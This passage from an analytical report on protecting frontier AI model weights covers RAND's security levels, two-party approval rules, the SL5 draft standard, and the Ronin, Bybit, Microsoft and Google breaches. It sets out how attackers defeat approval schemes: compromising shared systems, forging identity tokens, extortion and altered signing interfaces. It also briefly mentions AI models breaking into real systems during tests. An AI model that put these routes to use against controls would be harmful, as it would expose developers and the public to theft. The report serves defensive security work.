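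A two-person rule for entering server rooms would also make physical controls harder to evade. Most of the other methods don't involve a request that anyone could refuse. Organisational leverage is the most difficult case because the company itself grants the access. For example, an investor might promote a partnership with another institution, whose staff then receive legitimate accounts. RAND notes that the company may never realise that this has compromised it.

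### Where two-party control enters the scale

RAND generally placed a security measure at the lowest security level whose corresponding attackers scored above 1 on the attack vector it counters. Bribery and extortion both score 1 for OC2 attackers and 4 for OC3 attackers, so defences against them belong at SL3, as does multiparty authorisation.

At SL3, RAND also has security staff review any sensitive action before it goes ahead, even if that causes a significant delay. It has the company run background checks on all employees, extensively screen those with access to the weights every six months, and train staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. An approver who works near the requester might notice such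 signs, although convicted employees may have been more conspicuous than those who were never caught.

RAND's study can't show how much of SL3's protection comes from the two-party rule. The experts agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which ones provided most of the protection.

The calculation in the table shows why RAND doubles the number of independent security layers at each level above SL3. It assumes that the attacker must defeat every layer and that beating one does not make the next any easier.

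| Attacker's chance of beating any one layer | Two layers (SL3) | Four layers (SL4) | Eight layers (SL5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |

A capable attacker has good odds of getting through two layers of defense. Eight layers help a great deal if each is reasonably strong, but much less if the attacker can usually get through each one.

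RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 controls adapted from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible and are meant to protect weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. Only 29 vectors in the 2024 table score above 1 for OC3, so the newer report must use a different list or a different threshold.

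RAND had described its 2024 benchmarks as a rough guide, not a standard. A fixed set of controls gives developers and auditors something more definite to check. RAND designed the controls so that companies could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months. This timeline is a design goal, not a record of how long any company took, but it suggests that SL3 mainly requires a company to spend money and accept inconvenience.

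### Why specialists expect a determined state to succeed

A two-party rule makes an attacker compromise two people, and a state has the time to do it. Suppose the invented 2% chance of compromising any one authorised person, used in the earlier illustration, applies to each three-month period of a three-year attack. The chance of compromising two people then depends heavily on whether the defenders discover the accounts and devices the attacker has already taken over.

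| Situation | Two of 20 authorised people | Two of five authorised people |
|---|---|---|
| One three-month attempt | 6.0% | 0.4% |
| Three years, and defenders remove every foothold each quarter | 52% | 4.5% |
| Three years, and defenders find nothing | 95% | 29% |

In the last row, the attacker can compromise an engineer in the first year and wait for an approver in the third. This case is realistic because, according to RAND, most operations by advanced, persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. This is also why RAND asks companies to check frequently for signs of an existing intruder at SL3, and to check every device that can reach the weights continuously at SL4. In this example, clearing out intruders every quarter cuts the risk for the group of five by a factor of more than six.

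The calculation still assumes that the state goes after the key-holders. It can pursue the other routes at the same time:

- **The approval software.** A flaw in the system that checks approvals could let an attacker act without either person. A ready supply of zero-days scores 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.
- **The cloud provider and other suppliers.** Compromising the services and equipment that a company uses scores 5 for both state grades.
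- **The buildings.** Direct physical access to sensitive systems scores 3 for OC4 and 4 for OC5.
- **The people who run the systems.** Bribery and extortion each score 5 for OC5, and they work on administrators as well as approvers.

If a state has five independent routes of attack, each with a 20% chance of success, there is a 67% chance that at least one works. The developer has to defend against all of them. RAND stressed that spending more on defending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in another, so a stricter approval rule does not protect a badly guarded server room.

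A state can use extortion to create an opportunity for itself. RAND describes an adversary who persuades an employee to do a small favour, such as copying an unimportant file, and then threatens to report them unless they do more. The employee now has a reason to hide the relationship from colleagues. A two-party rule still requires someone else's approval, but the employee knows how colleagues judge requests and can help the attacker write a convincing one.

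Resources add to the attackers' advantage. RAND cites a newspaper report that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and testimony in which the FBI's director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. An OC5 operation involves about 1,000 people, under 1% of that workforce.

RAND thought its assessments probably understated the threat. Many of the national-security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. In its scoring, RAND also mostly assumed that the attacker was a foreign state working in secret. Protecting weights would be much harder in a country whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets, because officials there could demand the weights from the developer or its host.

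The argument holds only if the state wants the weights enough. RAND estimated that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it reserved OC5 for the handful of operations that matter most to them. A state choosing targets for those few operations must rank model weights against military plans and diplomatic secrets. A developer may therefore never face an OC5 operation while its model is one of several similar products, but may face one soon after it builds something that no other country has.

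### The view that SL3 is enough

RAND's experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, and others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

RAND's feasibility scores describe attacks on a company with SL1 security, so they do not refute the optimists. An SL3 company has removed direct access to the weights, requires two approvals, watches for unusual traffic and hires an elite outside team to attack it. Each extra step gives someone another chance to notice the intruder. A state that wants to keep its methods secret may also give up if the risk of exposure is too high, and RAND's estimates account for the attacker's willingness to proceed.

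But SL3 was not designed around the nine attack vectors that only states are likely to be able to use, because RAND generally assigned measures according to which attackers could use a vector. Some SL3 measures, such as guarded data centres and background checks, help anyway. However, background checks look for debts, criminal records and odd gaps in a career, and an intelligence agency that trains a candidate will have prepared for that.

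SL3 also still relies on software at critical points. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware there, and calls for dedicated hardware to enforce the most important rules. This matters against an attacker who can exploit many flaws unknown to defenders. RAND pointed to severe breaches at US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. Those breaches make it hard to believe that good commercial practice stops a top-priority operation, though they don't prove that SL3 would fail, since the affected systems may not have met it.

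The optimists' case is more convincing for an OC4 operation in which the state has many other targets. For OC5, it needs evidence that nobody has published, such as results from a long, well-funded attack on an SL3 system by people with intelligence experience. The pessimists go too far, because a defence that forces a state to use one of its few top-priority operations or reveal a valuable flaw makes the theft harder and less likely, even if it can't rule it out.

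The experts also agreed much more closely on feasibility for OC1 to OC3 than for the two state grades. The expectation that good security stops criminals therefore has broader expert support than any particular estimate of how easily a state would get through. Much of the evidence about states is secret, so people with government experience may well know more, but outsiders cannot check what they say.

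### What SL5 would require

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. It did not think off-the-shelf products and standard practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and it expected companies to need help from national-security agencies.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to specify the missing pieces. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 of the standard, a preliminary draft dated March 2026, covers only requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It adds stricter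 instructions to existing controls from SP 800-53.

The central idea is a network with no outside connection. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the machines that need direct access to the most sensitive models. Each enclave sits in a single building, runs only tested, cryptographically signed software, and does not let anyone write and run code interactively. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to stop the weights from leaving even if every other protection fails. Anyone who needs to move more data than the limit allows must carry it on encrypted storage devices.

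Two-party control applies to both software and physical access. Two people must approve operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian with the highest of five staff clearance levels. Companies can enforce this with an approval system or by splitting a cryptographic key between people. Anyone without that top clearance needs an escort to enter the protected rooms, and two authorised people must be present at all times, much as in RAND's SL5 benchmark.

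Thiergart and colleagues consider the approval rule particularly important because private companies cannot vet people thoroughly enough to counter a capable adversary. But if the vetting is too weak to detect a trained agent, both people involved in an approval have passed the same weak test. The draft therefore leaves open whether companies can reach SL5 without government help in screening staff, for example through classified contracts or new legal powers.

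The buildings follow standards that US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their most sensitive information. They generally have no windows or wireless devices and are shielded against radio emissions. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors that admit only authorised staff. Where sensitive material is left in the open, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes.

AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run the models, are a harder problem. Thiergart and colleagues want them to keep data safe even when an attacker controls the rest of the server or tampers with the hardware. According to their draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell generation still depends on the server's main processor for part of this protection, which is a weakness given the laboratory attacks on server processors. Because hardware features take years to develop, they advise AI companies to negotiate with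 chip makers while the designs can still be changed.

The bandwidth limit would prevent the large data exchanges that companies rely on when they spread one training run over several sites. The draft suggests, as a speculative alternative, carrying updates between sites on storage devices once a day. It leaves open whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row, so it invites ideas on how to train under the restriction.

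The design also supports only training, research and use inside the company, not a public service. Thiergart and colleagues expect that to matter less for the developer they have in mind, which is close to automating AI research and would earn more from using the model internally than from selling access. A company that depends on customers would have to withhold its best model from them or accept weaker protection for the copies that serve the public.

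### Where developers stand

In her May conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have begun work on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She said this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly. She was well placed to judge because she dealt with these companies' security staff as co-leader of the task force, but she was also arguing for more investment.

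A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, rates security at frontier AI companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. If both estimates are right, the industry rose by about half a level to one level in a year. The 2026 estimate may be too high, since Anthropic's own standard doesn't cover the insiders whom SL3 is meant to stop. Neither estimate comes from an audit. An independent assessor could use RAND's 262 controls to conduct one, provided that companies agreed to publish the result or at least share it with a regulator.

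SL5 differs from SL3 mostly in the time and construction it requires. RAND hopes that a company can introduce the SL3 controls within a year, while the task force expects SL5 to take until 2028 or 2029 even if companies begin preparing now. According to the draft, OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. The models that most need SL5 could therefore exist before any building is ready to hold them.

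Thiergart also explained why companies can't simply copy government practice. Many of their technical staff are not US citizens, official clearances take too long, and few researchers want to move to remote data centres. Strict limits on what staff may discuss with whom would also severely slow research. She thought the effort was probably three years late but could at least make attacks much more expensive.

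### Whether criminals are catching up with states

RAND's grades are based on people, time and money, so they work as long as a given number of specialists can do roughly the same amount each year. If AI takes over part of their work, headcount no longer indicates what a group can do, because ten people with capable AI agents might find as many flaws as 100 people could before.

RAND marked social engineering, password guessing and all five AI-specific attacks as likely to change very rapidly. It did not mark the search for zero-days. In 2025 Thiergart reported that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most cloud servers. She said people had until then considered this a relatively high bar for an AI model. Developers have since released considerably more capable models, including the Anthropic models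 that broke into real systems during tests. RAND's 2024 scores therefore probably understate what a criminal group can do with software today, though we can't tell from them by how much.

A ready supply of zero-days scores only 2 for OC3 but 4 for OC4. If AI closed that gap, a crime syndicate could attack a company's software much as an intelligence agency does in a standard operation. It would gain far less on most of the vectors that only states are likely to manage, because AI does not provide an agent with a ten-year career history, a stake in the company or soldiers to seize a building.

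RAND's score of 1 for criminals penetrating hardware security may already be out of date, because RAND gave it in 2024, before researchers published the cheap attacks on server memory.

Better software attacks threaten two-party control more than better bribery does, because they can bypass both approvers. If AI raised the chance of a common-cause failure in the earlier illustration from 1% to 5%, the total risk for a group of five would rise from 1.4% to about 5.4%, and requiring a third approver would reduce it only to about 5%. The company would gain more from simplifying the approval software, isolating it and having specialists search it for flaws.

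Defenders can use the same AI tools, and they can examine their own code first. At SL4, RAND already asks the security team to be able to find zero-days. Slow updates may be a more immediate weakness. RAND's SL3 benchmark gives staff two days to install critical security updates on personal devices and seven days on the systems that serve customers. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. If AI can turn that information into a working attack within hours, a seven-day deadline leaves the servers that hold the weights exposed for most of a week.

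## Real breaches of approval schemes and cloud providers

Real thefts partly test these expert judgements. Cryptocurrency companies often require a quorum to approve transfers of very large sums, so their losses show how approval rules fail against determined attackers. Breaches of cloud providers show how an intruder whose access looks valid can avoid triggering an approval request. The one case below from an AI company, which led to a conviction, involved documents taken from Google, not model weights.

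### Ronin: five signatures from one intrusion

Ronin is a blockchain, a shared public ledger of transactions, used by the online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a "bridge", a service that held their original currency while they spent a matching amount on Ronin. Nine computers called validators controlled the bridge, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them, according to Ronin's *Community Alert*. On 23 March 2022 an attacker obtained five signatures and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a currency pegged to the dollar, in two transactions. In a statement quoted by UPI (2022), the FBI valued the theft at $620 million and blamed Lazarus Group and APT38, which it associates with North Korea.

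According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, employees of Sky Mavis, the company that ran the network, were constantly receiving deceptive messages tailored to them, and the attacker compromised one employee. The attacker used that employee's access to get into the company's systems and reach its validators. Sky Mavis ran four of the network's nine validators, one short of a quorum.

The fifth signature came from the Axie DAO, a separate organisation with its own validator. In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, the Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so the attacker could still use it months later to obtain the signature after breaking into Sky Mavis.

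The earlier 2% example shows how much protection these two decisions removed. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of compromising any one organisation, and a different organisation runs each of the five validators outside Sky Mavis.

| Arrangement | Chance that an attacker obtains five signatures |
|---|---|
| Nine organisations run one validator each | About 1 in 2.7 million |
| One company runs four of the nine | About 1 in 520 |
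| That company can also obtain a fifth signature | 1 in 50 |

Putting four validators in one company made the theft about 5,000 times more likely in this example, and the forgotten permission made it another ten times more likely. An auditor who checked only that the bridge required five signatures out of nine would have seen no difference between the three rows. A developer has much the same problem if it requires three approvals for its weights but lets one team manage all the approvers' accounts and laptops.

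The validators also signed automatically, so the attacker did not have to persuade anyone. Sky Mavis said its redesigned bridge would require human involvement for withdrawals of this size. That would probably have helped, unless the attacker could also act as the approver. The company raised the number of validators to 11 and planned to reach 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. Extra validators make a theft harder only if independent organisations run them and none can sign for another.

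Sky Mavis did not notice the theft for six days because it had no system for tracking large withdrawals. It found out when a user reported that he could not withdraw 5,000 ether. Theft of model weights would not prompt such a complaint, because copying them leaves the originals in place.

### Bybit: three approvals for the wrong transaction

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept much of its ether in a "cold" wallet, separate from its everyday systems. On 21 February 2025 its staff approved what they believed was a scheduled transfer to its daily-use wallet. Bybit (2025) reported the same day that the attack had "masked the signing interface" and that the exchange had lost more than 400,000 ether and related tokens. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to a North Korean operation it calls TraderTraitor.

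Bybit's wallet required at least three people to sign, and the attackers obtained all of their signatures. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) reconstructed how in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. All three researchers work for NCC Group, the consultancy that reviewed the design of AWS's Nitro servers.

Bybit's signers managed the wallet through a website run by another company, Safe. The attackers took control of a Safe developer's computer and changed the site's code. The site still worked normally for other users, but when one of Bybit's signers prepared a transaction from the cold wallet, it sent a different transaction to the signer's device. After the signer approved it, the site displayed the original details again.

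The approved transaction replaced the program that governed the wallet rather than transferring funds. The attackers had written the new program, which let them empty the wallet without Bybit's signatures. The equivalent for model weights would be an approver who sees a request to read one log file but signs a change to the key-release policy that removes the need for approval.

Investigators broadly agree on how the attackers got in. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reported that Sygnia, a security firm, also traced the attack to a Safe developer's computer and found that the malicious code specifically targeted Bybit's signers.

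It is less clear how much responsibility the signers bear. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Andrew Fierman of the analysis firm Chainalysis said that they approved the transaction without checking its full details on their hardware devices. Rivas and colleagues agreed that the signers had not checked carefully, but showed that a check would have told most people little. A device that displayed the transaction would have shown mostly long strings of characters. One field revealed an unusual type of operation, but Bybit had legitimately used the same type in January, when it moved another token. Some devices show no details before asking the owner to sign.

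This is the common-cause failure from the earlier illustration, with the shared website as the single point that defeated everyone. Requiring five or ten signers would not have helped if they all used the same site. Three changes might have:

- **A separate display.** A device that decodes the transaction with its own software, and states its effect in plain words, does not depend on the website.
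- **Fewer possible actions.** Rivas and colleagues pointed out that Bybit used a general-purpose wallet with far more functions than it needed. A simpler wallet that could only transfer money would have had no function for replacing its own program.
- **An automatic policy check.** An internal service could have compared each signed transaction with fixed rules, such as a list of permitted operations, before the wallet carried it out.

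Bybit already had software that looked for suspicious withdrawals. According to Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point, such software is less effective when an attacker deceives people before a transaction reaches the blockchain, because the result can look like normal behaviour. A fixed rule against changing the wallet's program would not have depended on whether the behaviour looked normal.

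The wallet also accepted a signed transaction from anyone who submitted it, and the attackers submitted this one themselves. A system guarding weights can be stricter by acting on an approval only when the original requester presents it from a recognised device.

The two companies could measure and replace their losses. Bybit said it had enough assets to cover the theft, and Sky Mavis used new investment and its own funds to guarantee its users' money. After the Bybit theft, the FBI published a list of addresses that had held the stolen money and asked other companies to block them. A finance writer interviewed by Communications of the ACM said that investigators had recovered or frozen $40 million, about 3% of the total. A thief who copies model weights can use them without going through an exchange, and no public ledger records where the copies go.

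### Microsoft: a stolen key that opened other people's email

In May and June 2023, intruders read the email of senior US officials without stealing their passwords. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives the fullest official account. The board was a US government body of officials and industry specialists. It attributed the intrusion to a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which the board described as affiliated with China and engaged in espionage.

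When a user signs in to a cloud service, the login system issues a token, a signed message that other services accept as proof of the user's identity. It signs tokens with a secret key, so anyone who has the key can forge tokens for people who never signed in. Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as personal Hotmail addresses.

That key should not have worked on company and government accounts. But Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one place without adequately updating the software that programs used to tell them apart, so Exchange Online, its cloud email service, accepted consumer tokens for business accounts. With the key and this flaw, the intruders could access essentially any Exchange Online account.

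The intruders used it on 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before the Secretary of State visited Beijing. Microsoft believes the group limited its targets to reduce the chance of detection.

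No approver could have refused these requests, because they looked to the email service like an ordinary user reading her own mail. A two-person rule might have protected the signing key, but Microsoft doesn't know how the intruders obtained it, so it's unclear whether such a rule would have stopped them. Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider who took the key when the company created it to a quantum computer that broke the cryptography. It found no evidence of an insider.

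Retiring the key on schedule was a more basic control. It would have made the key useless to a group that had stolen it but not yet used it, however the theft happened. Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021, more than two years before the intrusion. It replaced its consumer keys by hand, stopped doing so in 2021 after the process caused a major outage, and had no system to warn staff that a key was too old. Regular key replacement is therefore as important to a developer as requiring approval to use keys.

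#### What a forged identity does to an approval rule

A two-party rule works only if the system can tell the two people apart. If the approval software accepts the cloud provider's tokens as proof of identity, an intruder who can forge those tokens can make a request as one person and approve it as another, and the log would show a normal request and approval by two authorised people.

The board found that the stolen key could have given access to other applications that trusted it, whether or not their designers intended that trust. Microsoft was confident that the intruders had used the key only on Exchange Online. Access to email alone would weaken an approval system that emails codes to its approvers, as AWS's now does, though the intruder would still need to sign in as the approver.

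The board reported that industry specialists link Storm-0558, the group behind the 2023 intrusion, to the 2011 theft from RSA, whose SecurID devices generated login codes for tens of millions of people. The intruders took secret keys used to generate those codes, so the codes gave less protection as a second login step than users supposed. The security keys that RAND recommends generally create their secrets on the device itself, so the manufacturer has no central list of them for intruders to steal.

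Signed approvals, like those that hardware security modules accept, would withstand this attack if the storage system checked the signatures itself. An intruder with the provider's signing key could impersonate an approver's account but could not produce the approver's signature. The intruder could still succeed if the provider's administrators, or anyone impersonating them, could change the storage system's rules.

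#### How the State Department noticed

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. On 15 June 2023 its security staff noticed unusual access to the department's email, and the next day a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule compared a log of every program that opened a mailbox with normal behaviour. It had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been innocent, but the staff investigated anyway.

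The department could write the rule only because it had paid for a more expensive licence that included the log. CISA later recreated most of the attack and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. The forged tokens passed the login checks but did not hide the reading of the emails. A developer should therefore log access to weights at the storage system and the key service, because even an intruder with a perfect false identity has to read the file or request the key there.

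The State Department told the FBI that intruders had accessed its mailboxes between 13 and 20 June, so its first warning came about two days after the access began. The Commerce Department had no such log. Microsoft notified it on 23 June, 17 days after the intruders first accessed its data on 6 June, according to later records. In the running example, a thief who needed six days to copy a two-terabyte model under the cap would have about a third of it after two days and all of it long before 17 days had passed.

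That comparison favours the thief, because 60,000 emails, even at a megabyte each, would total 60 gigabytes, or 3% of the two-terabyte file. The case shows that a patient intruder can take a small amount of data from a major provider unnoticed, so it is more relevant to the theft of encryption keys than of weights.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, and blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors and an inadequate security culture at Microsoft. It found that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked, which is somewhat reassuring about those providers, though the finding rests on what they told the board. The board also recommended that the US government update FedRAMP and create a process for special reviews after serious incidents.

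### Entra ID: a flaw that could have reached almost any customer

Two years later, a security researcher found a flaw in another part of Microsoft's login systems that could have done more damage. The flaw was in Entra ID, which organisations use to manage their staff's accounts for Microsoft's cloud. Each customer has a separate directory, called a tenant. *One Token to rule them all*, which the researcher published in September 2025, describes how a token obtained in his own test tenant let him act as any user in another tenant.

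Microsoft's services used undocumented "actor tokens" to act on behalf of users when communicating with each other. An old interface accepted these tokens without properly checking which customer they came from. An attacker could have posed as a customer's global administrator, the most powerful type of account, and given herself rights over everything the customer kept in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The customer's own access policies did not apply to these tokens, so no setting could have prevented the attack.

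A false global administrator could also have bypassed the approval rule for a developer's weights in Azure. The attacker could create accounts, grant them permissions and take over existing ones. If those accounts controlled who could approve access, one attacker could have acted as both requester and approver. As in Microsoft's 2023 case, the defence is to put the final check outside the provider's login system. A key service run by a second company that accepted only signatures from the approvers' hardware would have rejected the false administrator's approvals.

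This flaw is not known to have led to a breach. The researcher tested it only on tenants he was allowed to use. He reported it on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix worldwide three days later. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the public record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity score of 10, and CISA's entry in that record lists only proof-of-concept exploitation. Microsoft said its internal records showed no abuse.

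That last assurance is useful but incomplete, because the old interface did not log who read data through it, and issuing an actor token left no record either. Changes to a tenant usually left a trace, but they looked as if a real administrator had made them. Microsoft can see more than its customers can, but a customer would have had little evidence to independently verify that nobody had read its directory.

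The provider fixed the flaw quickly and customers had to do nothing, which shows one advantage of using a cloud provider. The flaw also shows the risk of many organisations relying on one provider. Organisations often invite outsiders into their tenants as guests, and a guest's record contained the information needed to impersonate her in her home tenant. The researcher, who did not try this, estimated that an attacker could have followed these links from tenant to tenant and gathered enough information within minutes to compromise most tenants in the world.

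He thought the flaw probably could not have been used to cross from Microsoft's public cloud into its separate national clouds, because those sign their tokens with different keys, but he could not test this. He suspected that customers within the same national cloud were exposed to one another. This difference gives some support to RAND's advice at SL3 to keep weights in a cloud network reserved for sensitive data.

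The US board had already mentioned another breach at Microsoft, disclosed in January 2024, in which hackers working for a different state reached corporate email, source code and internal systems. Three serious failures at one provider within about two years show that a developer cannot assume a major provider's identity service will always work. They do not show that cloud hosting is worse than self-hosting, because few AI developers could run a login system more securely than Microsoft does, and fewer outsiders would examine a developer's own system.

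### Google: an engineer with documents to copy

On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice announcement *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, he took thousands of pages for the benefit of China. Bloomberg Government (2026) reported that the documents concerned AI chip technology and that he took them to build a startup in China.

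Accounts differ on how much the engineer took. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports, citing court records, that he removed more than 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023. Fox Business' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* gives the government's larger count of more than 1,000 files and about 14,000 pages, including the 105 documents at the core of the case. The two figures may count different sets of documents.

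The material described Google's custom chips, its networking technology and the software that runs AI workloads on them. None of these reports describes the theft of a model's weights or mentions a two-party rule on the documents. Such a rule would be hard to run because engineers consult design documents all day. If a colleague had to approve each use, approvals would become as routine as the permission requests in Anthropic's experiment.

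Limits on outgoing data would also have done little. If each of the 14,000 pages took up 100 kilobytes, they would total 1.4 gigabytes. Under the running example's cap of 4 megabytes a second, copying them out would take about six minutes, compared with almost six days for the two-terabyte model.

Ding uploaded files to his personal Google Cloud account, and prosecutors said he disguised the activity to avoid Google's security systems. For someone inside Google, a transfer to Google's own cloud may look less suspicious than one to an unknown server. A rule based on who owns the destination account, and not only which company runs it, would address this. Anthropic's rule against writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter is a control of that kind. The case also shows that theft by an employee can continue for a long time, since the copying that Help Net Security describes lasted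 almost a year.

### What the record leaves out

None of the five cases involved a frontier model's weights, and they don't show whether anyone has stolen such weights. A developer might not detect a theft, or might not disclose it.

Thefts are more likely to become public when they are easy to notice. Stolen cryptocurrency disappears from its owner's account in a transfer anyone can see, while a stolen email remains in its mailbox. Microsoft's intruders might have continued for much longer if one customer had not bought better logs and studied them. The board also heard that the intrusion may have begun before the published date of 15 May, because that date partly reflected how long Microsoft kept its logs. A list of known breaches therefore probably understates what states have achieved, which fits what RAND's experts said about state attacks.

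A victim's public account of a breach can be wrong. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the stolen key had most probably come from a file saved when a system crashed. In November it told the board that it had found no evidence of such a file, but it did not correct the announcement until March 2024, after repeated questions. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it described a theft of its weights soon after discovering it, and outsiders would be less likely to catch the mistake because most countries have no equivalent of the board.

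Thefts that a second approver prevented are even harder to count. If a colleague refuses a suspicious request, the log shows only a refusal, and the would-be thief can claim the request was a mistake. An engineer who decides not to steal because she would need a colleague's help leaves no record. The value of two-party control comes largely from preventing such thefts, so examining only successful ones makes the rule look less effective than it is.

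For the same reason, we cannot estimate from Ronin and Bybit how often a quorum fails. If 100 capable groups had attacked similar schemes, two successes would mean a failure rate of 2%, but if only four had tried, it would be 50%. The cases are better evidence of how approval rules fail. In both, the thieves obtained every signature they needed without recruiting any key-holder, and each company's loss depended on something its key-holders shared.

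| Case | Who was blamed, and by whom | Scale | Two-party control | What might have stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | North Korean hackers, by the FBI | $620 million | Present as five of nine validators, but one company could obtain all five signatures | Removing the old permission, and human approval of large withdrawals |
| Bybit, 2025 | North Korean hackers, by the FBI | About $1.5 billion | Present, with at least three signers who relied on the same altered website | A separate display of what each person was signing, and fixed limits on what the wallet could do |
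| Microsoft email, 2023 | Storm-0558, linked to China, by Microsoft and the US board | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | Irrelevant to reading email with a forged token; might have protected the signing key | Retiring the key on time, and access logs for every customer |
| Entra ID flaw, 2025 | Nobody, since Microsoft found no abuse | Potentially almost every customer | Open to bypass where Entra ID accounts controlled the approvals | Approvers' signatures checked outside the provider's login system |
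| Google documents, 2022–2023 | Linwei Ding, convicted by a US jury | 2,000 to 14,000 pages, depending on the count | Not mentioned in reports, and impractical for everyday documents | Blocking uploads to personal accounts |
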